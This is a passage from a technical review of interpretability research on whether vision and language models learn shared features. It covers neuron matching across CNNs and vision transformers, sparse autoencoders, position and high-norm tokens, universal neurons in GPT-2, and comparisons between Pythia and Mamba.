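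This complicates the idea that larger models converge. Whole layers might become more similar in geometry as models grow, as Huh and colleagues propose, even while a growing majority of neurons have no counterpart. The generators and classifiers were all transformers, so the study does not show how CNNs fit this trend.

Matching on generated images could also have distorted the results. Dravid and colleagues compared OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both real and generated images, and the generated images gave 93% as many matches as the real ones. The two sets of matches had a Jaccard index of about 0.8, so most matches appeared in both sets, but a minority appeared in only one.

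### Why mixed neurons are hard to match

A feature can exist in both networks without producing a match. Suppose a neuron in each network gets a share $p$ of its variance from the same feature, and the rest from features that differ between the two neurons. If all these features are unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is $p$. Two neurons that each combine five equally strong features but share only one have a correlation of 0.2. Under the 0.5 threshold in the table for AlexNet, both would count as having no counterpart.

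Dravid and colleagues built a mathematical model of this effect. They ranked features by importance, with the feature of rank $r$ having importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ and $\beta > 1$. The isolation $s_r$ of a feature compares how much of a neuron's variance comes from that feature with how much comes from everything else, in the neuron that represents it best. In the example above, $s_r = p/(1-p)$. The network then chooses the isolation of each feature to maximise

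$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean feature brings little benefit. The limit $\kappa N$ means that a network with more neurons can isolate more features.

At the best solution, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, so $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is constant. This gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad\text{for } r < r_0, \qquad s_r = 0 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

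Substituting this into the limit shows that the cutoff $r_0$ and the number of features isolated well enough for matching both grow in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the number of neurons. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

That agreement only weakly supports the model, since some value of $\beta$ would fit any exponent below 1. A better test is the model's prediction that matched neurons become purer as networks grow while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.4, the 20 images that most excited each neuron and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. In OpenCLIP, the share of neurons judged to have a single meaning rose with network size among matched neurons and fell among the others. Mixed neurons are harder to match, so matched neurons would be purer under almost any account,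 but that doesn't explain why the gap grows. The test used only each neuron's top 20 images, so it leaves out weaker responses.

Counting matched neurons therefore gives a lower limit on what two networks share. The undercount may be worse in ViTs if their neurons are more polysemantic than those of CNNs. This is plausible for the larger models but hard to confirm without measuring both in the same way. ViTs also have coarser activation maps than the early layers of a CNN. A ViT with 16-pixel patches has a 14-by-14 map for a 224-by-224 image, and enlarging that map does not restore the missing detail. Even a perfect counterpart of a CNN's edge or curve detector would therefore have a reduced correlation with it.

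### Visualising the units of a vision transformer

Researchers can also compare what excites the units of a ViT with existing findings on CNNs. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) used feature visualisation. For each unit, they optimised an image to maximise the unit's total activation over all patches. They penalised differences between neighbouring pixels to suppress noise, and randomly shifted the image and its colours so that the result would not depend on exact pixel values.

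The method failed on the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to compare patches and pass on information. The images were mostly high-frequency patterns with no obvious meaning. The method worked much better on the hidden units of each MLP, which are four times as numerous. Ghiasi and colleagues think the network packs too many features into the smaller vectors for any one coordinate to have a clear meaning. Another reason could be that some of these spaces have no special axes. A search for shared units might therefore find nothing if it used the wrong part of a ViT.

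In the MLPs, as in CNNs, early layers contained edges and textures, later ones parts of objects, and the deepest ones whole objects. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports a similar progression in ViTs, from colours and patterns in the early layers to objects in the late ones. However, in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) conclude that the first patch vectors in a ViT already contain rich semantic detail, unlike those in a CNN. The findings may be compatible, because the first patch vectors can preserve nearly everything in the image, so a picture of their contents will look detailed even if no unit yet responds to an object.

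A shared progression from edges to objects is a weaker form of similarity than a shared set of features, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not match individual ViT units with individual CNN units. Their direct comparisons of the two architectures found differences. With only the background of an image visible, ViT-B/16 had a top-5 accuracy of 31.6% (the correct class was among its five best guesses), against 18.7% for ResNet-50. Removing fine texture also harmed ResNets more than ViTs. The texture result is relevant to high-low frequency detectors, but it does not show that ViTs lack them, because a network can contain a feature that its classifications hardly depend on.

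The training objective also affected the features, so two models with the same architecture can have different late features. A CLIP model with a ViT architecture had one unit that responded to skulls, tombstones, bloody weapons and zombies, and another that responded to many things connected with music. Ghiasi and colleagues did not see such broad categories in ViTs trained only on class labels.

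Feature visualisations can mislead, which matters when they are the main evidence that two units are the same. For one CLIP unit, the optimised image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the unit most suggested that it responds to repetition of any object. Someone who saw only the optimised image might have matched the unit with a crowd detector in another network. Ghiasi and colleagues avoided this by showing photographs alongside every visualisation.

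*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) takes up the reliability of feature visualisation as a problem in its own right. A simple example shows how badly the method could fail in principle. Suppose a unit's response to an image $x$ is

$$g(x)\,a(x) + \big(1-g(x)\big)\,b(x)$$

where $g$ is close to 1 for photographs and close to 0 for the unnatural images that optimisation passes through. The visualisation would show what excites $b$, but the response to photographs would depend almost entirely on $a$. Two units could then have identical visualisations and do different jobs. Nothing suggests that ordinary networks contain such an extreme arrangement for curves, where drawings and photographs agree with the optimised images. For a unit in a new model, though, the agreement needs checking.

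### One dictionary for several models

SAEs can avoid the problem of mixed neurons because they represent features as directions. Researchers can train an SAE on each model and compare the features afterwards, or train one dictionary for all the models. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) uses the second approach. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and its own list of directions $D^{(i)}$, but all the models share the same numbered list of concepts, so concept 50, for example, has one direction in each model.

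At every training step, the method picks one model at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ as a few active concepts. It then uses those concepts to reconstruct the activations of all $M$ models on the same images, and minimises the total error

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\big(A^{(i)}\big)\,D^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

A concept reduces the error most if it can be detected in any of the models and helps to reconstruct all of them.

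Thasarathan and colleagues trained such a dictionary on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from images with captions) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. The shared concepts ranged from colours and curves to the haunches of animals and faces in crowds. More widely shared concepts tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations. DINOv2 had some features that the other two lacked. All three models are transformers, so these results provide evidence about training objectives but little about CNNs.

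The shared list is convenient, but it makes the models look more alike. A concept found in only one of the three models helps with only a third of the reconstructions, so the limited space on the list tends to go to concepts that help with all of them. The method can also merge features that merely correlate. If one model has a fur feature and another a dog feature, and their correlation is 0.9, predicting either from the other leaves only $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$ of its variance unexplained. Training would often favor one shared entry for both features over two separate entries.

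Thasarathan and colleagues optimise a separate image for each model to excite the same concept, then compare the images, which could expose such mergers. If one image shows a patch of fur and another a whole dog, the models share a dictionary entry but not a feature. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) also compares models through concepts that people can interpret, so they can see what a similarity score consists of, but it is still necessary to separate each concept from its correlates.

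### Controls for a claim of shared features

SAE features also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They saw the same effect in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features depended more on the seed than those trained with a penalty on activity, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model really uses.

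The universal SAE keeps only the $k$ strongest features, as do the SAEs that Kim and colleagues used to find curve features in a ViT. The 30% comes from a language model and may not hold for images, but it is a reason for caution about one result from the shared dictionary. Thasarathan and colleagues report that joint training finds shared features that SAEs trained on single models do not. This could be an advantage of joint training, or the separate SAEs could have missed those features because of their seeds. Training each kind of SAE several times would help distinguish these explanations. Good reconstruction is not enough to rule out an effect of seeds, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

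A percentage of features shared by a CNN and a ViT therefore needs two reference points: the chance level, from shuffled images or untrained networks, and the agreement between two SAEs trained on the same network. If $c$ is the share found across architectures, $f$ the chance level and $w$ the share found within one network, a fairer figure is

$$\frac{c-f}{w-f}$$

If chance agreement is 5% and networks trained from different seeds agree at 30%, a 25% match across architectures would be 80% of the above-chance agreement the method could find. Retraining the CNN from another seed would provide a third useful comparison, separating the effect of architecture from the variation that Li and colleagues found between copies of one network.

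This correction does not solve the fur and dog problem, because features that only correlate could also match in both reference experiments. Researchers could tell such features apart using pictures of dogs with their fur texture removed and of fur without a dog. A matched pair should respond the same way to all of these pictures, including those not used for matching. No one has reported such a test for most of the units and concepts in these studies, although the drawings for testing curve detectors already exist.

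## Features that depend on the architecture

Matching experiments are designed to find features that two networks share, so they reveal little about the rest. Some unmatched features may have counterparts that the method missed, but researchers have traced others to a particular design choice, such as cutting the image into patches or averaging over the whole image before classifying it. These are the clearest counterexamples to strong universality, because researchers can predict from the design choice which networks will lack the feature.

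### Position in vision transformers

Some features in a ViT respond to where a patch is instead of what it contains. Kim and colleagues searched automatically for these position features among the SAE features of a ViT. In early layers, each one is active mainly on one row, one column or one patch. In later layers, the active regions are blurrier, probably because attention mixes information between patches. Together, the position features cover the whole grid.

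Kim and colleagues trace these features to the ViT's positional encodings. They don't describe an experiment without the encodings, but the design of the network supports their explanation. Without them, a standard ViT would treat the patches as an unordered collection, so shuffling the patches would only shuffle the outputs in the same way. A feature could then respond to the top row only indirectly, for example by detecting sky.

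### Position in convolutional networks

A CNN has no position vectors and applies the same filters everywhere, so it has no obvious source of information about position. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested whether two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152, contain such information. They froze each network and trained one small convolutional layer to turn its activations into a map of position, such as a gradient from left to right. The correct map was the same for every image, so the image's content could not help predict it.

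A small layer trained on a network's features predicted a map of left-to-right position in the image. On photographs, the rank correlation between the predicted and correct maps was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16, but only 0.01 when the layer was trained directly on the pixels. With ResNet-152, the correlation was 0.99 even on completely black images.

The information comes from the border. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros so that the output stays the same size. Take a row of seven pixels that all have the value 1, and a filter with the weights $(1, 1, 1)$. With a zero added at each end, three layers of this filter give

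| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The effect of the border moves one step inwards at each layer. By the third layer, every distance from the border has its own value, and filters with unequal weights could also distinguish left from right. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that CNNs without padding do not encode position.

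Information about position can even survive global average pooling, a step near the end of many CNNs that replaces each channel's map with its average. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, trained a ResNet-18 to identify which cell of a grid contained a small picture, using only these averages. The network was 100% accurate, even with 49 cells. This is possible because different channels can respond to different parts of the image, so the active channels indicate where the picture is.

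Shuffling the channels at random after the averaging reduced accuracy at locating the picture to 79% with nine cells and 21% with 49. Accuracy at recognising the object in the picture fell less, from 82% to 70% with 49 cells. The paper concludes that information about position depends on the order of the channels, while information about meaning mostly does not. The comparison is a little uneven, because there were always ten kinds of object but up to 49 positions.

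The same study found channels specific to one region of the image, such as the left side, and showed that attacking them could impair a network's predictions in that region. These channels are the closest known counterpart to the ViT's position features. A ViT receives position with its input, while a CNN has to derive it from the image border over several layers. An early CNN layer can't have a feature for a particular place in the middle of the image, because the border's effect hasn't reached the middle yet, so the two architectures must differ at that depth.

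### The patch grid

The L-shaped corner feature in the first layer of a ViT, which misses corners that fall across several patches, has a different cause. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose patches are 4 by 4 pixels, and a feature adds up the pixels in the left column and the bottom row of a patch, subtracts 4, and applies a ReLU. Below, an L fits exactly into the left of two patches, and then moves half a patch to the right:

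$$\left[\begin{array}{cccc|cccc}1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\1&1&1&1&0&0&0&0\end{array}\right] \qquad \left[\begin{array}{cccc|cccc}0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&1&1&1&1&0&0\end{array}\right]$$

In the first position, the left patch gives $7 - 4 = 3$. In the second, each patch contains only two of the required pixels, so both give $2 - 4 = -2$, which the ReLU turns into zero. A CNN that moves the same filter one pixel at a time also applies it two pixels further to the right, where it gives 3 again.

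A ViT could learn a separate corner feature for each offset within a 16-pixel patch, but that would take $16 \times 16 = 256$ features. It could also combine the pieces of a corner in a later layer, after attention has moved information between patches. Kim and colleagues report that deeper features use more of the surrounding image, and that one in the sixth layer responds to the foreheads of various animals. They don't test whether such features still depend on the patch grid.

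CNNs have a milder version of the problem because many of their layers move the filter by more than one pixel. If the filter in the example moved two pixels at a time, an L shifted by one pixel would overlap with it in at most three places and go undetected. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* reports that a ResNet-18 gave an ImageNet photograph the same label only 89.5% of the time after a random shift of up to eight pixels. The architectures therefore differ in how coarse their grids are, and a fair comparison of two features should include small shifts.

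### High-norm tokens and registers

Each vector in a transformer's sequence is a token, and the vector's length is its norm. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that a few patch tokens in large ViTs had about ten times the norm of the others. These made up 2.37% of tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

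To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens:

| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the patch's position | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Reconstruct the patch's pixels | Error of 18.4 | Error of 25.2 |
| Identify the type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patch but contained a lot about the whole image. On ImageNet, classifying images from a single high-norm token gave 69.0% accuracy, against 65.8% from an ordinary patch token, a much smaller gap than on some other datasets. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognise patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens as storage.

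The researchers then retrained the models with registers, extra learned tokens added to the input sequence and discarded at the end. High norms now appeared in the registers instead of the patches. In a model with one register, classifying aircraft from that token alone was 71.1% accurate, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in a comparable model without registers.

A CNN would seem to have little use for storing information in a spare patch of background, since information from most of the image could not reach that patch in one step, as it can through attention. But not all vision transformers have these high-norm tokens. Darcet and colleagues found none in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, and only after a third of the training. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed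 the result for DINO but found high-norm tokens in some small models trained with labels or captions. The training method must therefore matter as well as the architecture, though neither group could fully explain how.

High-norm tokens also do not have the same role in every transformer. Baxevanakis and colleagues examined Swin, which limits attention to small windows, and PVT, which reduces the resolution in stages. In the Swin model, high-norm tokens reconstructed their pixels slightly better than ordinary ones. In the PVT model, classifying the image from high-norm tokens was less accurate than from ordinary ones (63.5% against 69.3%). These comparisons define high-norm tokens as the top 2% by norm in every model, so they may include tokens that don't form a distinct group.

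Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten neurons in one MLP, which had consistently large activations on the affected patches. They could move the high norms to any patch they chose by copying the strongest activations of such neurons there and setting those activations to zero elsewhere. They could also move the high norms to an extra token initialized to zeros, without retraining or losing accuracy on ImageNet. Switching the neurons off instead reduced accuracy by about 20%.

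Jiang and colleagues describe these neurons' role as independent of the image, and point out that correlating activations with image features can't reveal it. This is a problem for the matching methods. The neurons fire on plain background, so someone who looked only at the patches that activate a neuron most strongly might call it a background detector and pair it with a real background detector in a CNN.

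The tokens can also distort comparisons of whole layers. If 2% of tokens have ten times the norm of the rest, each has 100 times the squared length, and their share of the total is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 100}{0.02 \times 100 + 0.98} \approx 67\%$$

A CKA score calculated from patch tokens, or an SAE trained on them without rescaling, could depend mostly on a few background patches.

### Bands from global pooling

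Architecture also shapes the weights of CNNs. In *Weight Banding* (2021), Petrov, Voss and colleagues found horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. The weights vary with vertical position but hardly at all with horizontal position. AlexNet has no such stripes. It also has no global average pooling, so its classifier can use each position separately.

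Petrov and colleagues suspected that the bands preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy. They tested this on a simple CNN, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Bands in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| None | Horizontal |
| Rotate the training images by 90 degrees | Vertical |
| Remove the pooling before the classifier | None |
| Average each row but keep the rows separate | None, but bands appear one layer earlier |

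The rotation shows that the direction of the bands comes from the photographs, but the architecture also matters, since removing the pooling changed the result. The last result surprised the researchers because a network that keeps its rows separate should have less need for bands. When they repeated the first two changes in the three well-known networks, both had the expected effect, except that VGG19 kept its bands without the pooling.

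These experiments provide better causal evidence than most comparisons between public models, which differ in many ways at once. They also show that "depends on the architecture" can be too simple a description, because neither the pooling nor the photographs alone would produce horizontal bands.

### Specialised branches

Some CNNs split a layer into branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. Black-and-white Gabor filters formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) report that the same division appears when they retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other architectures, or train on the Places dataset.

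The branches of InceptionV1 specialise too. All 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the branch with 5-by-5 filters, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If the 30 neurons were placed at random in the layer, the probability of this would be about $0.2^{30}$, or one in $10^{21}$.

Filter size, rather than branching itself, could cause this specialisation, since the branches of InceptionV1 also differ in filter size. Voss and colleagues doubt this because the 5-by-5 branch specialises in curves in one layer but in colour in the layer before, although the two layers contain fairly similar features. But Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, reports that in later layers similar features tend to appear in branches with the same filter size. AlexNet provides clearer evidence because the filters in its two first-layer branches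 are the same size.

Voss and colleagues also asked whether branches create these groups or only make them visible. They took the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and ignored their signs. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, in a network trained on ImageNet and in one trained on Places. The second seemed to separate neurons by frequency. This suggested that a layer with four branches would group neurons by frequency as well as colour, and a small network they built with four branches appeared to do so.

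A network's branches may mostly determine where its features sit, and the division between colour and black-and-white features may exist without branches. In that case, a comparison that treated each branch as a unit would show a difference between the networks that might not appear when comparing their features.

### Whether the exceptions only serve the machinery

A defender of universality could reply that the exceptions only manage information inside the network. A ViT needs to keep track of its patches and store global information somewhere, and a CNN with pooling needs to preserve information about vertical position. On this view, features that describe image content, such as edges and curves, would still recur.

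The register experiments support this reply fairly well. Darcet and colleagues compared ordinary patches in models with and without registers. Linear models predicted a patch's position with 65.8% accuracy in the model with registers and 66.3% in the model without, and pixel reconstruction errors were 16.0 and 15.9, respectively. The storage moved to the registers, and the information in the ordinary patches stayed about the same. However, two models can contain the same information and still have different features, so this doesn't establish that the content features were unchanged.

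The reply works less well for the corner feature. A corner is part of the image's content, but the patch grid determines which corners the feature detects. Position is also partly content, because the sky is usually at the top of a photograph, which helps a network recognise birds. In a ViT, position features contribute to a feature for the left side of an object, so position and content features are not separate in the circuit either.

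The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers call a feature "machinery" whenever they can't find it in a second network, because content features will then recur by definition. To avoid this, they would need to sort the first network's features before looking at the second, using a rule that doesn't depend on whether a feature recurs. For instance, they could move one object around the image, then put different objects in the same place. A feature that responds to the place regardless of the object would count as machinery, and one that responds to the object wherever it appears would count as content. A neuron like those in OpenCLIP would count as machinery if researchers could transfer its activity to a blank token without affecting the output. Features that respond to both place and object, like the corner feature, would need a separate category.

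The reply could then be tested. If it is right, content features should recur between a CNN and a ViT about as often as between two copies of the same network trained from different seeds, and machinery features should recur less often. If content features also recurred much less often across architectures than across seeds, the exceptions would not be limited to machinery features.

Changing one design choice at a time would be a stronger test. If padding only supplies position, a CNN trained without it should lose its position channels but keep a full family of curve detectors with the same tuning. Smaller patches should shrink the corner feature's blind spots without changing its preferred shape. Adding registers should change the SAE features of ordinary patches no more than retraining from a new seed does. Researchers have already trained networks with most of these changes, but they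 measured accuracy, position or norms and did not compare individual features.

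## What transfers to language models and other sequence models

Some of the agreement between vision models probably comes from photographs, which are full of edges and of sharp objects in front of blurred backgrounds. Text has different regularities. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so two models with the same list receive the same symbols. Features that detect one particular token are therefore the most likely to recur across models, much as edge filters are in vision.

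Most language models are transformers. They work like a ViT with tokens in place of patches, except that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching MLP neurons in five copies of the language model GPT-2 medium that differ only in their random seed. Using 100 million tokens of text, they correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four. They also measured how well each neuron matched the coordinates of a randomly rotated layer, which have no special status. Their score for neuron $i$ is

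$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation with coordinate $j$ of the same copy after the rotation. A neuron counts as universal if its score exceeds 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.75, against 0.2 for the rotated coordinates, scores 0.55 and passes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines this threshold.

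Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The rule is stricter than the one Li and colleagues used for AlexNet, so these percentages can't be compared with theirs. But in both studies, changing only the seed left many neurons without a close counterpart, so individual neurons are a poor unit for comparing language models as well as vision models.

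The few neurons that did recur were mostly easy to interpret:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | One word or piece of a word | First two layers |
| Alphabet | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subset of the single-token neurons |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, such as a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
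| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms | Throughout |
| Context | A topic or kind of text, such as medical abstracts | Not reported |

The alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters. The position neurons correspond to position features in ViTs, which is not surprising because language models and ViTs both receive position information with their input.

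Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons in vision models were more likely to have one meaning than unmatched ones. Matching seems to be a good way to find interpretable neurons in both language and vision models, though it leaves most of the network unexplained.

### What the recurring neurons do

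Two neurons with correlated activations respond to the same text, but they may affect the rest of the network differently, so Gurnee and colleagues also examined the neurons' output weights. Many late neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities became more common from about the middle of the network onwards. Near the very end, neurons that lower probabilities became much more common instead.

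A rarer type of neuron controls how confident the prediction is. Before the model calculates its scores for the next token, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. One neuron in the last layer adds a large vector to the stream. This vector has little direct effect on any token's score, but it increases the divisor, which shrinks all the scores together. If the scores for three tokens are 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to about 67%, 24% and 9% but keeps the tokens in the same order.

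Gurnee and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's activation at different values and comparing the effect with that of doing the same to 20 random neurons. Higher values made the predictions less certain while mostly preserving the ranking of the tokens. They also found a neuron with nearly the opposite output direction, which made predictions more certain. They caution that the model may use the first neuron for more than expressing uncertainty, because raising its activation sometimes made predictions more certain.

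Other neurons switch off attention heads. A head in GPT-2 often attends almost entirely to the first token of a text, which contributes little to the head's output. When the researchers removed one neuron's contribution to one head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Switching them off significantly increased the models' prediction error. This is useful evidence about their function, but Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so switching them off might do more damage for that reason alone. The fairest comparison is with other neurons that have equally large weights.

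### Matching models after a rotation

The residual stream's coordinates have no special status, so two copies of a model could represent the same features in entirely different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, argues that they do. It covers nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and several copies of a tiny transformer that processes sequences of brackets.

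McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one copy and applied it to the others. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. In Pythia-70m, the average score was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then used a single batch of text to find the rotation that best aligned the activations of the two copies:

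$$R = \arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\lVert A_2\,O - A_1\rVert_F$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ contain the two copies' activations on the same text. After this rotation, the SAE's score rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

The best rotation looked random. For a random rotation in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions, the expected distance from no rotation is $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32.00$, and the measured average was 31.99. This is expected if nothing makes separately trained models share coordinates.

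The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they seem. In the bracket model, the same kind of SAE scored 0.94 to 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same average and pairwise correlations as real activations, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for rotated activations from other copies. A rotation that only aligned the highest-variance directions could therefore raise the score a lot without matching individual features.

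The features' activations are a better test, and they matched only partly. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two copies rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation above 0.5.

Another result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy and compared the directions in the two dictionaries without rotating either. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average was above 0.9. With 512 dimensions and a dictionary eight times as large, the best match for a random direction would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.2. McCann proposes that the directions for writing features agree while those for reading them are rotated. But an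 SAE has to write its reconstruction in its own model's coordinates, so a random rotation should change the writing directions too. The directions may match because the SAEs started from identical random directions and many features hardly moved during training. Comparing the directions before and after training would test this.

McCann also predicts that steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, will work in another copy after the same rotation. The reported experiments applied the vectors without rotating them. In Pythia-70m, the unrotated vectors consistently changed the other copies' predictions more than those of the copy they came from. This fits with the copies having different coordinates, but it doesn't show that rotating the vectors would make them work in another copy.

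Results from the bracket models also suggest that activations agree more closely between copies than weights do. Even after McCann reordered neurons and heads, rescaled neurons and rotated the residual stream, the weights of two copies differed by hundreds of times the preset limit. All the copies had nearly identical outputs, but the effects of removing individual components from one copy correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects of removing the corresponding components from another. This test covered ten components in a very small model, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

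### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

Comparing the activations of features avoids the rotation problem, because each model can have its own SAE. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this approach to compare the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba, a language model without attention. Each Mamba layer keeps a running state that summarises the text so far. At token $i$, the state is

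$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

where $c_i$ combines the current token with the three before it in a small convolution. $F_a$ determines how much of the old state to keep, and $F_b$ what to add. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly, but Mamba has to have stored the necessary information in its state.

Both models learned from the same collection of text and have the same list of tokens, so the comparison mostly isolates architecture. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer, showed both models a million tokens, and found the most correlated Mamba feature for each Pythia feature. They repeated the comparison between two Pythia models with different seeds, and between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model:

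| Comparison | Average of the best correlations |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAEs produced most of the shortfall from perfect agreement. Average agreement between Pythia and Mamba was just 0.02 lower than between Pythia models trained with different seeds. Comparing Pythia's and Mamba's neurons directly showed almost no similarity. Features from RWKV, another model without standard attention, gave only slightly lower results than Mamba's. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24.

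This is good evidence that changing the architecture need not change the features much, and the two seed comparisons make it more convincing than a single percentage would. However, the comparison is slightly biased towards Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates for the best match. Measuring how much agreement comes from the text alone would also require a comparison with untrained models.

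The text itself could explain much of the similarity, because the best matches were mostly simple features. Over 30% of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95, and features with correlations close to 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or part of a word. Like edge filters learned from photographs, such features may recur because of the input rather than anything particular to neural networks. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, so a moderate correlation doesn't necessarily mean a poor match. Features with correlations below 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

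### Induction circuits with and without attention

Language models often continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Mrs Pomfrey" and later another "Mrs", a model is likely to predict "Pomfrey" again. Researchers write the pattern as [A][B]...[A], where the correct next token is [B].

Two attention heads in different layers of a transformer can continue a repeated sequence. If [B] followed [A] earlier in the text, the first head attends from [B] to [A] and adds to the vector at [B] the information that [A] came before it. When [A] appears again, the second head, called an induction head, attends to [B] and copies it into the prediction.

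To find the equivalent in Mamba, Wang and colleagues ran the model on random sequences and then on copies with a different token in place of [B]. They transferred one internal value at a time from the altered run to the original and measured the change in the score for [B]. Transferring the state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, depending on the distance between the two [A]s. Layer 20 had the next most consistent effect, a change of 0.7 to 2 points.

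In layer 17, the convolution combines [A] and [B], and the layer stores the result in its state. When [A] appears again, the model uses it to retrieve [B]. Wang and colleagues describe this as the same algorithm that transformers use.

The timing is different in Mamba, where the information enters the state one token late, at the token after [B]. Changing the convolution's output there lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while changing it at [B] had almost no effect. The architecture doesn't force this delay, since the convolution at [B] already covers both [A] and [B]. Wang and colleagues also saw the delay in an early look at a second task, in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. They don't know why it occurs.

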